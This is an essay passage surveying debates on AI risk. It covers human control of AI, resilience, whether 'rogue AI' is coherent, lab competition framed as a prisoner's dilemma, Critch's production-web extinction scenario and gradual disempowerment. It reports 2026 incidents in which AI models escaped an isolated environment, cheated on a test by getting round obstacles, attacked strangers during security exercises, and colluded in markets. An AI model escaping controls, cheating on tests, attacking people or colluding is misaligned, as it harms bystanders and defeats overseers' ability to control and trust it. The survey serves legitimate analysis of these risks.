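Even if AI outperforms people at many tasks, people might still control it. Narayanan and Kapoor think discussions of control focus too much on two extremes: trusting an aligned model to make safe decisions, and having a human approve every action. They expect human approval to become a formality or to make those who require it lose out to less careful competitors, as in the bank example.

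People who see AI as a technology under human direction prefer control methods that engineers already use for other complex systems. Auditors can check a system before and during its use, and circuit breakers can stop it when it crosses a set limit. Designers can give each program access only to what it needs for its task, a rule known in computer security as "least privilege". They can also make important actions reversible. A simpler and more reliable AI system can supervise a more capable one.

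More and more human work would then consist of controlling AI and specifying what it should do. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to the Industrial Revolution, before which most jobs were manual labour. Many factory workers now monitor machines, program robots and deal with breakdowns. Truck drivers already inspect the vehicle, secure the load and deal with customers, and AI will probably take over motorway driving long before these tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to bring about most of this change, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be worth buying. oliviahelens replies that a company in a race may accept the mistakes if this lets it move faster.

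For the same reason, Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that misaligned AI will cause a catastrophe. They argue that if a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them, its owners would switch it off and redesign it long before anyone gave it control of a factory. They recognise that a system might behave well until it had enough power, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn, but they consider deception an engineering problem that developers can work on, with AI's help, before and after release. They call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research could settle whether it is.

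The incidents of 2026 support this reasoning only in part. AISI had left internet access open in its security exercise, so a strict least-privilege rule would have kept the agents away from real people. But OpenAI had put its models in an isolated environment, and they escaped. External limits work only as long as the system cannot remove them, and the skill at finding software flaws that makes a model useful for security also makes it better at removing them. Early testing did not prevent the problem either, since Claude Mythos 5 had gone through Anthropic's pre-release checks before it attacked strangers.

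AI could also gain power in a way that controls on individual systems would not prevent. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel agrees that clever individuals are often powerless. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty. But Britain had many people like Trevithick, which helped it to build an empire. Similarly, Patel expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary capitalist ways, without any one AI outwitting humanity. This could happen even if each firm kept its own systems under perfect control.

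### Resilience and the problem of attackers

Narayanan and Kapoor's main defence against catastrophe is resilience, which means preparing society to limit and recover from harm whatever its source. They argue that model developers cannot prevent misuse because a model often lacks the context to recognise it. A model asked for a persuasive email cannot tell whether the user is a marketer or a criminal phishing for passwords. Email filters, browser protections and staff training can stop the attack later, whether a person or an AI wrote the message. Likewise, companies that make synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences.

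Many of these defences would also help against a misaligned AI, which would have to get through the same secured networks as a human attacker. Narayanan and Kapoor also include much broader measures, such as protecting the free press, giving whistleblowers legal protection and hiring more technical experts in government. They consider most of these worth doing however AI develops. The exceptions are measures that spread powerful AI more widely, such as encouraging the release of open models. These would help if AI is normal technology, but they could make a superintelligence harder to control.

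The journalist Derek Thompson accepts half of this view. He agrees that AI has changed the labour market slowly, but thinks its risks are abnormal because it can develop dangerous abilities that its developers did not expect. He thinks this justifies extraordinary government action, including restrictions on what companies may release.

In their reply, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that slow adoption offers no protection against misuse, because an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. Their case on misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability.

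Kapoor and Narayanan's best evidence that defenders can gain more than attackers comes from computer security. For years, anyone has been able to download programs that automatically search for software flaws at a scale no human could match. These programs became mainly defensive tools, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems than attackers do. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that such transitions can be rough. In the early years of the internet, 15-year-olds brought down major shopping sites and search engines, and many schools, hospitals and power grids are still poorly defended.

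They also describe the American government as bad at the patient, coordinated work that resilience requires, and its efforts so far as underwhelming. This weakens their answer to Thompson. If managing dangerous capabilities depends on resilience, and governments have hardly begun to build it, then misuse is not yet a normal risk even by their own account. They reply that restrictions on AI companies would help for only a few months before others caught up, so building resilience is urgent either way.

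### What changed by November 2026

Scott Alexander, a blogger and one of the writers of *AI 2027*, was surprised that *AI as Normal Technology* barely mentioned recursive self-improvement, the loop in which AI builds better AI. In their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor answered that the obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI lie largely outside the system, so a system cannot remove them by improving its own design. They also thought the field was nowhere near such a loop, but conceded in a footnote that achieving one would make their whole thesis more likely to be wrong.

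A year later, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan had made recursive self-improvement the first item on their research agenda. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) announces their research organisation, STABL, and restates their view in four theses. They consider advanced AI transformative, but think the pace of human and organisational change will limit how quickly it transforms society. They value existing institutions as a source of stability, but want serious reforms to them. They also want a wide range of defences in which resilience is central and alignment is only one part.

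Most of this was already in the 2025 essay, but its targets were people who expected superintelligence. Kapoor and colleagues now also criticise people who treat present professions and rules as fixed and want technology to fit around them. Their examples are resistance to self-driving cars, which they say are safer than human drivers, and bans on legal advice from AI. In medicine, they agree with sceptics that slow clinical trials would hold back an AI that discovered drugs quickly, but they also want to ask how to make the trials faster.

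In their argument about safety, the slow steps between a capability and its effects give people time to catch mistakes. The new organisation wants to shorten some of these steps, which creates some tension with that argument. Pointless delays can be cut without losing useful checks, but someone has to tell the two apart, and a slow trial can include both.

On self-improvement, Kapoor and colleagues expect capabilities to keep rising quickly but see a "growing chasm" between tasks with easily checked answers and open-ended ones. They asked AI agents to do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers the agents produced. They plan to repeat the test with newer models, which could give early warning if their view is failing.

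### How fast AI is changing research and the economy

AI's share of the work is easiest to see in programming. oliviahelens reports that some companies now write very little code by hand, and that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, wrote about 90% of its own code. Automating most of the coding may not speed up research by as much, because researchers also have to choose questions, design experiments and judge the results.

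Most tests of progress towards recursive self-improvement use tasks with easily checked answers. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that AI has improved rapidly on such tasks. The papers that their reviewers rejected are some evidence that these tests overstate how much research AI can do alone, but one set of papers is weak evidence about the next generation of models.

More research may not bring proportionally faster progress. When Narayanan and Kapoor wrote their 2025 essay, the number of AI papers was doubling in less than two years. But they cite an analysis of 241 academic subjects which found that it is harder for new ideas to gain attention in fields that publish more. AI agents that produced thousands of competent papers on popular ideas could make this worse.

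People who disagree about superintelligence can still agree that benchmarks are a poor guide to practical work. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025), a joint statement by members of both camps, predicted that AI would probably saturate existing benchmarks by 2028 but would still fail at some routine real-world tasks until at least 2029.

The rest of the economy seems to be changing much more slowly than AI methods and the work of AI companies. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, Thompson agrees about the labour market because GDP growth is average, unemployment is below 5%, and employment and wages are rising even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable to automation. But economy-wide figures can hide losses in particular occupations, and Kapoor and Narayanan themselves mention copywriters and translators.

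Adoption is harder to judge because it depends on what one counts. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but its use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor summarise the difference as "deployment is not diffusion", because a company can release a new capability to hundreds of millions of people overnight and most of them may ignore it. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users chose them on any given day. Similarly, most of the British financial firms described earlier had deployed AI agents, but very few had given them broad autonomy.

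oliviahelens objects that a survey of adults leaves out companies that build AI into their own software, and probably misses the heaviest individual users. The figures are also old for a field that changes this quickly, so they are better evidence of how adoption began than of where it stands in late 2026.

The evidence so far fits Narayanan and Kapoor's separation of methods from adoption fairly well. Methods have improved quickly, with no visible effect yet on the economy. But twenty months is too short to test a forecast that spans decades, and the start of a rapid change would probably not show up in productivity statistics.

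Slow adoption of AI across the economy also offers little reassurance about AI companies, which can adopt it sooner than other industries. Anthropic, for example, has let AI write most of Claude Code. Slow adoption by hospitals and law firms would not protect against a serious failure inside such a company.

### Is "rogue AI" a contradiction?

In *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, Archer and Suhendra (2026) make a more philosophical case that AI is under human direction. Ken Archer works on responsible AI at Microsoft, and Nobel Suhendra studies computer science at Oxford. They argue that the idea of a rogue AI contradicts itself, and that neither the blackmail test nor the attack on Hugging Face is an example of an AI going rogue.

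Archer and Suhendra describe the fear that an AI system will do anything to fulfil a harmless request. Chess engines have always pursued their goal single-mindedly, but nobody feared them, because they work in a closed world where every situation is a legal position and the goal never changes. An AI that could defeat humanity would have to cope with an open world full of surprises. Archer and Suhendra think that this includes noticing when events have made a plan absurd and then questioning the plan, so an AI with truly general intelligence would question a ruinous command.

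They call language models "plot extenders", which continue whatever story the context has begun and cannot detect from inside the story that it has stopped making sense. On this account, the incidents show the limits of the models' intelligence.

The argument is weakest where it moves from coping with surprises to questioning goals. An agent that meets an obstacle has to reconsider its means, but it can do this very well without asking whether its goal is worth pursuing. A burglar who finds the door locked and tries the window has changed his method but still intends to steal. OpenAI's models got around several obstacles to cheat on a test. Mythos 5 could recognise the harm in an attack when researchers asked about it, but often attacked anyway.

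Archer and Suhendra could reply that this is what they mean by a lack of general intelligence. But if a system without general intelligence in their sense can still break into a company, harm on that scale doesn't require it. How much more harm such a system could do is an empirical question. oliviahelens imagines an AI that takes over the world because it judges this to be the best way to solve a famous mathematical problem. Taking over the world would need far more judgement about people and institutions than breaking into a server does, and systems with such judgement might also be better at questioning absurd goals. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis implies that nobody should count on this, and Archer and Suhendra give no evidence from actual systems that the two abilities develop together.

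They think talk of rogue AI conceals a real risk from AI that people can control. Their account also implies that if a model can never take responsibility for the plans it carries out, the people who gave it those plans remain responsible.

### AI as a cultural and social technology

Some social scientists go further and deny that large models are agents. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) compares them to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use information that others have gathered. A market price condenses many facts about production into one figure that a buyer can act on. A language model similarly condenses a huge amount of human writing into something that people can search, combine and transform. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is, in effect, drawing on thousands of earlier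 applicants and on the workers who rated the model's answers during training.

Farrell and colleagues suggest that people mistake such systems for agents because stories have always used invented characters, such as Hercules and Peter Rabbit, to pass on information. They consider chatbots the successors of these characters. They also complain that commentators in the technology industry reduce political questions about AI to a battle between machines and humans, when earlier struggles over technology were about which people gained and which lost.

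The dangers they describe are therefore social. Models work best in situations that are common in their training data, so they may make culture more uniform and handle unusual cases badly. A few companies own the models, which may let them profit at the expense of the writers and artists whose work the models condense. Two of the four, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026) that training for good average performance makes models less accurate in rare situations. Small groups may therefore suffer most, and a model's output may give no sign that it is less reliable in these cases.

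This account explains what a model learns from training better than it explains what companies now do with models. In 2025 Farrell and colleagues wrote that models "simply sample and generate text and images". By 2026 developers had connected the same kind of model to tools and set it to work for hours on tasks such as the security exercises in which agents attacked strangers, which is unlike anything a library catalogue has done. Farrell and colleagues allow that future systems might be more like agents, but Farrell and Shalizi still consider it a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making. They may be right about motives, since the agents in AISI's exercise seemed to have no goal beyond their task, but the people they attacked had to deal with their actions regardless of motive.

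The comparison with markets and bureaucracies also complicates the idea of human direction. Both consist of human decisions and neither has intentions, yet Farrell and Shalizi observe that they often seem monstrous to the people they harm. Before the 2008 financial crisis, central banks followed a few key figures that made the economy look stable while trouble built up in the housing market. Market prices similarly leave out the harm done by carbon emissions. A manufacturer who chose to pay for that harm would have higher costs than its competitors, and no single manufacturer can impose the carbon tax or similar measure needed to include it in everyone's prices.

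## The case that the danger lies in competition between institutions

People who see competition as the main danger from AI expect automation to lead to results that nobody wants, even if no machine rebels and nobody is especially greedy. They expect it to follow the same pattern as carbon emissions. A manufacturer that can't afford to pay for its own emissions doesn't want a hotter climate, and neither do its competitors, but each does what makes sense given what the others are doing, and the climate gets hotter.

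### Two firms and a human check

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has a simple model of the problem. Two competing firms, such as the bank that replaced its loan officers and that bank's faster rival, can each keep or drop human review of their AI agents' decisions. The invented numbers below represent how well each firm does, with the first firm's result listed first.

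| | Second firm keeps review | Second firm drops review |
|---|---|---|
| First firm keeps review | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| First firm drops review | 5, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the second firm keeps review, the first gets 3 by keeping it and 5 by dropping it, because it can then serve customers faster and take some of its rival's business. If the second firm drops review, the first gets 1 by keeping it and 2 by dropping it. So the first firm does better by dropping review whatever the second does. The second firm is in the same position, so both drop review and get 2, although both would get 3 if they both kept it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Explaining it to the managers wouldn't help, since neither firm can fix it alone.

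Now suppose a regulator imposes a fine of 3 on any firm that drops review. Dropping review then gives a firm 2 instead of 5 if the other firm keeps it, and −1 instead of 2 if the other firm drops it. Keeping review is now better in both cases, so both firms keep it and get 3, and neither pays the fine. Any penalty above 2 would have the same effect. With a penalty of 1.5, each firm would want to drop review only if the other kept it, so one firm would probably keep review and the other would drop it. Detection matters just as much, because a fine of 3 that the regulator imposes only half the time averages 1.5.

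Among other things, the model leaves out repeated competition and reputation. Real firms compete for years, so each could keep review as long as the other does, and drop it for good if the other ever drops it. With these numbers, that arrangement holds if both firms care about each round at least two-thirds as much as the one before. It breaks down if a firm can drop review in secret, or if it expects this round's winner to get so far ahead that later rounds hardly matter. Reputation can also replace the fine if customers or employees punish a careless firm severely enough.

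Accidents that hurt everyone make the outcome worse without necessarily changing anyone's choice. Suppose each firm that drops review causes accidents that reduce both firms' payoffs by 0.9, perhaps by scaring customers away from the whole industry. If both drop review, each ends up with 0.2 instead of 2. Dropping review is still the better choice for each firm, since keeping it doesn't protect a firm from its rival's accidents. A selfish firm keeps review whatever its rival does only if its own accidents would reduce its payoff by more than 2. The table also ignores losses to people outside the two firms. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, quote Jason Matheny's argument that extinction risks are market failures for a similar reason, because whoever invests in reducing them gets no noticeable benefit.

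### Processes that continue whoever takes part

Andrew Critch, who co-wrote that report, later gave a more general account in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), which describes processes that tend towards the same outcome whichever people, firms or machines carry out the steps. A group walking to a restaurant is a harmless example. The process is robust because if something distracts one walker, the others carry on and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because anyone can walk in front. Someone who wanted to keep just one member away from the restaurant might find it easier to change the whole group's plan.

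The incentives in the two-firm game also don't depend on who makes the decisions. New managers would face the same payoffs, and so would an AI system that took over their decisions. Robustness also requires what Critch calls a control loop, a mechanism that corrects departures, as a thermostat corrects the temperature of a room. Competition can do this in an economy. A company that automates less than its rivals loses customers and investors, so it either catches up or shrinks. Either way, a larger share of production ends up with the companies that automated more.

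This is why one firm's good intentions may achieve so little. Suppose a manager cares enough about wrongly refused applicants to accept a result of 1 instead of 2. The firm keeps its human check but earns less than its rival, so it has less money to grow. Even if the owners don't replace the manager, customers keep moving to the other firm. Critch warns against treating the process as an agent with wishes. Describing it as a control loop lets people predict a general trend, such as machines replacing people, without knowing which company will move first.

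### The Production Web

Critch's main illustration begins with software that helps managers run a company. It works so well that it takes over most of their jobs, sometimes including the chief executive's. Companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies start trading mainly with each other, in materials, construction, utilities and robotic manufacturing, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. They replace their human workers and give them generous severance pay. Human-run banks are too slow for them, so they switch to digital currencies, which leaves auditors without a paper trail.

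For a while people benefit greatly from this, because goods are plentiful and cheap. Low prices also make it hard to bring an antitrust case against the companies, since antitrust policy is based mainly on harm to consumers. Company boards can no longer tell whether the companies are serving humanity or merely placating it. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people are too dependent on the factories to stop them. The companies gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which humans need and machines don't, and humanity dies out.

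Critch then changes the details. Engineers lose their jobs before managers do, but the ending is the same. Banks automate to keep up. Governments demand detailed reports from the companies, but some countries attract the companies with looser rules, and stricter countries have to relax theirs or lose importance. In the fastest version, organisations run by software start covering the Earth with factories in their second year. The variants are meant to show that fixing one participant would not be enough. A bank that modernises or a government that asks the right questions changes who does what, but the competition driving the process continues.

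Two war stories make the same point without involving a market. Two countries each build an AI system to detect attacks, and each threatens to answer an attack with total annihilation. In one version the retaliation is automatic. In the other, officials monitor the system under public instructions to retaliate if it reports an attack. In both versions, one malfunction kills everyone. The officials add little protection because their job is to do what the system indicates. Critch accepts that more reliable detectors would help, but the policy of deterring threats with threats is also a cause of the disaster.

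Critch's scenarios don't prove that real economies behave this way, since he wrote every version to end in extinction. One reader, who recommends the post to every researcher he mentors, still finds some of its assumptions unconvincing, especially that a large part of the economy always makes the most efficient change. Big companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers can revolt. The slow spread of electric motors through factories supports this objection. Competition could still produce the same result more slowly, but governments would then have more time to change the rules.

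The story also involves misaligned machines. The companies' real objectives come from training and are opaque, and Paul Christiano doubts that AI which obeyed its owners would let events go so far. Critch sees no need to choose between blaming the machines and blaming the process, just as there is no need to choose between chemistry and biology when describing the body. He wants AI systems and companies to care strongly about human survival, and he also wants competitive pressure reduced to a "tolerable level", though he admits that nobody has yet worked out what that level is.

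Experiments with AI agents provide some evidence that their interactions can cause harm. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) describes studies in which agents divided up markets or competed less without being told to. Each agent pursued its assigned goal, and the result was collusion. Too little competition harmed customers in these cases, so reducing competition can't be the whole remedy. Like Critch, Pierucci and colleagues treat safety partly as a problem of mechanism design, which means writing rules under which self-interested behaviour leads to a good result.

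### Corporations as slow AI

In December 2017, two science-fiction writers independently compared corporations to misaligned machines. Charles Stross, in a talk at a hackers' congress in Germany, called corporations "slow AI" that had been pursuing narrow goals for centuries. Ted Chiang wrote an essay about Elon Musk's example of an AI that is told to pick strawberries and ends up covering the world with strawberry fields. To Chiang, this sounded like a technology start-up trying to gain market share at any cost. He suspected that executives imagined superintelligence this way because their own companies behaved like that.

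The comparison is good evidence that an organisation can do great harm while most of its employees behave decently. It also gives some reason for hope, because societies have learned to fine corporations, break them up and close them down. Corporations work at human speed and through human employees, who can refuse an order or talk to a journalist. Fewer people could do so if AI did most of the work.

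The comparison is not a reason to dismiss worries about misaligned AI. If people have struggled for centuries to control corporations, that gives little reason to expect success with something faster. The comparison also differs from Critch's argument, because Chiang's start-up has bad goals, while both firms in the two-firm game could have decent ones.

Chiang said in 2021 that "most fears about AI are best understood as fears about capitalism." The security expert Bruce Schneier quotes this in *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems*, but thinks some of the fears are about technology. He imagines an AI assistant that could give a doctor more time to listen to each patient. The practice's managers could instead give that doctor five times as many patients and fire the other four doctors. The software is the same in both cases, so Schneier attributes the choice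 to market incentives.

Schneier would make companies pay the energy and environmental costs of AI, tax their profits and redistribute the money, enforce antitrust law, and give corporations duties to more than their majority shareholders. He points to Apertus, a Swiss model that public institutions trained on licensed data and existing public computers, as proof that developers can work without a profit motive. He opposes slowing AI down and thinks China's success with openly released models shows that pledges to hold back are futile.

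These reforms would distribute the gains from AI more fairly, but they may not do much to slow the race. China's developers work under a different political and economic system, and Schneier himself suggests that China may be seeking national influence. Strict antitrust enforcement could even speed up the race by keeping more laboratories in competition and making it harder for them to agree on limits.

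### What people in the laboratories report

Some of the best evidence of competitive pressure comes from people who work under it. In May 2026 Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke at the Vatican when Pope Leo XIV presented *Magnifica humanitas*, an encyclical on AI. He said that every leading laboratory, including his own, works under incentives that "can sometimes conflict with doing the right thing" (Olah, 2026). The incentives he listed were the need to stay commercially viable and at the frontier of research, geopolitical pressure, and pride and ambition. He wanted serious critics from outside the industry because of these pressures. Pride and ambition would remain even if the companies stopped competing. Wagman (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that "the next tier of risk is actually AI companies themselves".

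In July, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. They included Amodei, Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety, according to Fortune (2026). The statement, reprinted in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, describes "intense competitive pressure" on companies and countries not to slow down alone. One signatory, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, wrote that this pressure rewards whoever is willing to move fastest and accept the most risk. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the situation in terms of the two-firm game and concluded that no laboratory could risk slowing down alone.

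The signatories asked the American government to help develop ways to slow down later, so signing did not commit their employers to anything. They were also a small minority. According to an early count that Mowshowitz quotes, they made up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff.

Competition is also a convenient excuse for a company that wants to move fast anyway. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom, but notes that Anthropic is winning that race and preparing to sell shares. The leading company may well benefit from rules that keep every company in its current position. Still, employees of rival companies independently describe the same pressure, and Olah's remarks had no obvious commercial benefit for his own company.

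### OpenAI stops first

In 2026 OpenAI slowed down more than once without waiting for its competitors, which no laboratory would do if the two-firm game described them exactly. After its models broke into Hugging Face in July, it stopped running its most advanced models on research tasks that let them execute code or use tools with internet access. For two weeks it also paused some reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the new security measures caused "great cost and delays" to research. Monitoring alone used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored.

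Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) points out that OpenAI announced this days after Anthropic had said its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. In September OpenAI again paused training and testing of its most capable models. It did so at a "real competitive cost" and without knowing whether its rivals followed similar standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Reuters reported that month that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October, because it fell short in alignment tests.

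The two-firm game can explain these decisions once it includes accidents and reputation. The attack on Hugging Face was public and embarrassing, so OpenAI suffered much of the damage from its own carelessness. Employees mattered too. Several of OpenAI's safety leaders had recently left, and Andrew Freedman, head of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have gone without a pause. When skilled staff are scarce and care about safety, competition to hire them can push a company towards caution.

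A leading laboratory can pause alone for a few weeks. It is much less clear that it could do so for a year while a rival overtook it. OpenAI restarted its large training run on 28 August. Six days later it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, which it said surpassed Anthropic's best models. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) described the company as trying to regain the initiative. Freedman expected the length of such pauses to depend on market pressure and on how hard it is for a company to verify alignment internally.

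### Agreements to slow down

OpenAI used what it lost by pausing in September as an argument for common rules. In November, Pachocki proposed that developers agree to limit how capable their models may become until they can monitor AI behaviour well enough. *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* (do Rosario, 2026) reports that the limits would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A week later, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed similar industry-wide limits, arguing that common standards would let developers be cautious without losing ground to rivals (News, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026).

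In the two-firm game, the proposal would be an agreement to keep review with no fine for breaking it. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that the proposal does not specify where the first limit would be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement. OpenAI has promised to publish its perplexity figures, but it calculates them on its own internal code, so outsiders can't check them.

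An unenforced agreement might still work if the laboratories' preferences differ from those in a prisoner's dilemma, where a firm would cut corners even if it knew its rival was being careful. People at the laboratories often suggest that they would gladly slow down if they were sure the others would too. If they mean it, reliable information about each other's conduct could be enough, but otherwise the agreement needs penalties.

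Amodei wants penalties, or at least a law. In September he called for AI capabilities to improve more slowly, with outside evaluators inside every leading laboratory and an antitrust exemption so that companies could agree on a pace. By November he was proposing to let public agencies or licensed testers block the training or release of a model. Diario TI reports that he also wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successor. Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

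The antitrust exemption matters because an agreement between rivals to slow down can look like an illegal cartel. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) proposes legislation and guidance from regulators to make such coordination possible. In September 2026 the sponsors of three state laws on AI safety urged the laboratories to immediately set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework", in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026).

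Any penalty also depends on detecting violations. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* notes that the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them, but allowed them underground. Later arms agreements capped missiles, which satellites could count. A data centre training a more powerful model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. This is a good reason to put evaluators inside the laboratories, though companies and governments would have to let them in.

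### Regulation and races to the top

Competition has often coexisted with high safety standards. Critch acknowledges this and cites a 2020 study of AI in aviation in which Will Hunt stressed that industries can also race to the top or the middle. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying is extremely safe. A crash is public, investigators usually find the cause, and a regulator must certify an aircraft before it carries passengers. This system can still fail. Boeing developed the 737 MAX under pressure from a more fuel-efficient Airbus, and the American regulator had left much of the certification work to Boeing employees.

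AI failures can be harder to see than plane crashes, as suggested by a January incident that Anthropic didn't discover until August. AI models also change much faster than laws. But this history does show that competition doesn't have to end badly, and Critch doesn't claim otherwise. He thinks the problems in his stories are tractable and that some agent-agnostic processes are good. For example, he endorses Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield's proposal for market-like competition to find better ways of regulating AI.

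Anthropic has tried to make laboratories compete on safety. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calls this a "race to the top". His second essay explains how hiring helps. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

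This strategy works best for practices that job candidates can see and care about. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the method but objects that Anthropic also has to race towards superintelligence to stay influential, which makes its rivals race harder. He thinks this is a bad exchange because he considers even Anthropic's standards far too low. Amodei defends the strategy, but his call for slower development and binding law suggests it has not been enough.

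National law can penalize every company in a country but not their foreign competitors, a difficulty Critch wrote into his story about countries with looser rules. The New Indian Express describes a mathematical model of a race between two players, by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, in which the outcome depends partly on how much each player expects to gain by winning. Donald Trump has said that "Whoever wins AI, wins". For a government that believes this, the 5 in the two-firm game might be 50 instead, and a penalty of 3 would no longer deter it from moving first.

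In one of the model's outcomes, the leader pauses and the player behind rushes to overtake it. Amodei would mainly address this by widening America's lead, through measures such as restricting China's access to advanced chips. In the model, however, the player behind stops rushing when it comes to expect greater harm from a catastrophe, and reducing its supply of chips doesn't change that expectation. Telling Beijing about accidents in American laboratories would therefore be valuable. Amodei devotes one sentence of his September essay to this idea and three paragraphs to chips.

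## The case that institutions will stop needing people

Competition can push firms and governments to automate work that their leaders would rather leave to people. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that once firms and governments have automated nearly all of this work, people would slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state, and might never get it back. This could happen without a sudden jump in AI's abilities and without any AI system seizing power.

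The process is "gradual" only compared with an overnight takeover. Zvi Mowshowitz, who agrees with nearly all of the argument, points out in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that it might take just a few years. He also distinguishes between when humanity runs out of ways to escape and when people die, which could be much later. David Duvenaud, one of the paper's six authors, told the podcaster Rob Wiblin in August 2025 that he put the chance of humanity losing much of what it values by 2100 at 70–80%.

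### The argument in six claims

Kulveit and colleagues build their case from six claims:

1. Large systems such as economies and governments serve people's interests fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep these systems on course partly through deliberate acts, such as voting, and partly because the systems run on human work and thought.
3. If the systems come to depend less on people, both kinds of influence weaken.
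4. Where the systems already reward harmful results, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one can make the others worse.
6. If enough of them fail together, people will no longer be able to command resources or affect outcomes, and may even be unable to keep themselves alive.

People exert explicit influence on purpose, by voting, boycotting a company or going on strike. They have implicit influence whenever an institution needs them. A government that needs fit soldiers and skilled workers has a reason to pay for clinics and schools even if nobody demands them. Explicit influence often depends on the implicit kind. A strike, for example, only hurts an employer who needs the strikers. Kulveit and colleagues think people underrate implicit influence because no society has ever had to do without it.

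Some critics doubt that institutions serve people well even now. The economist Tyler Cowen asks in Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025) when humans were ever in control. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the framework assumes institutions work well enough to correct themselves, and that if this assumption is wrong, everything that follows would need re-examining. Mowshowitz also thinks institutions are often terrible at giving people what they want, and that people get by because modern economies produce so much that plenty is left even under bad management.

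The argument can apply even to dictators who ignore public opinion, because they have still had to keep enough people alive and fit to farm, fight and stand guard. If AI removed that need, it would remove a limit on how badly the worst governments can treat people.

### The economy

In the United States, pay for work has made up about 60% of GDP for more than a century, and consumer spending is around 70%. Most of the economy therefore consists of people making things for other people. Someone who buys a coffee relies on farmers, drivers and baristas, most of whom work for the money and spend it on what others produce.

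Earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people to do the rest. A calculator does the arithmetic, but someone still has to know which sum to do. Kulveit and colleagues, following the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, think AI could take over that judgement too, across nearly all mental work. Workers could then no longer move up to more complex jobs, and they would lose the income that gives businesses a reason to serve them.

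Besides competition, two things might lead institutions to replace people with AI quickly. Employers have to pay payroll taxes, meet minimum wages and follow safety rules for people, but they face few such requirements for AI. People also have less reason to learn a skill once they expect AI to take it over. If fewer students train as translators, for example, agencies will have fewer to hire and will turn to AI sooner.

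Kulveit and colleagues include a simple model, inspired by simulations by Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages rise at first as automation spreads and then collapse before it is complete. This is plausibly because cheap machine work makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, until so few are left that workers have to compete for them. Strong wage and employment figures, like those Derek Thompson cites, are therefore weak evidence against the argument. A lasting fall in labour's 60% share would be better evidence for it.

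### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may live better than they do now but have less and less say in economic decisions. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is rich.

People can grow richer and lose influence at the same time. For illustration, suppose an economy's output grows from 100 to 1,000 while labour's share falls from 60% to 1%, and households also receive a tenth of the remaining 990 as dividends or government payments.

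| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | 100 | 1,000 |
| Wages | 60 | 10 |
| Other household income | not counted | 99 |
| Total household income | 60 | 109 |
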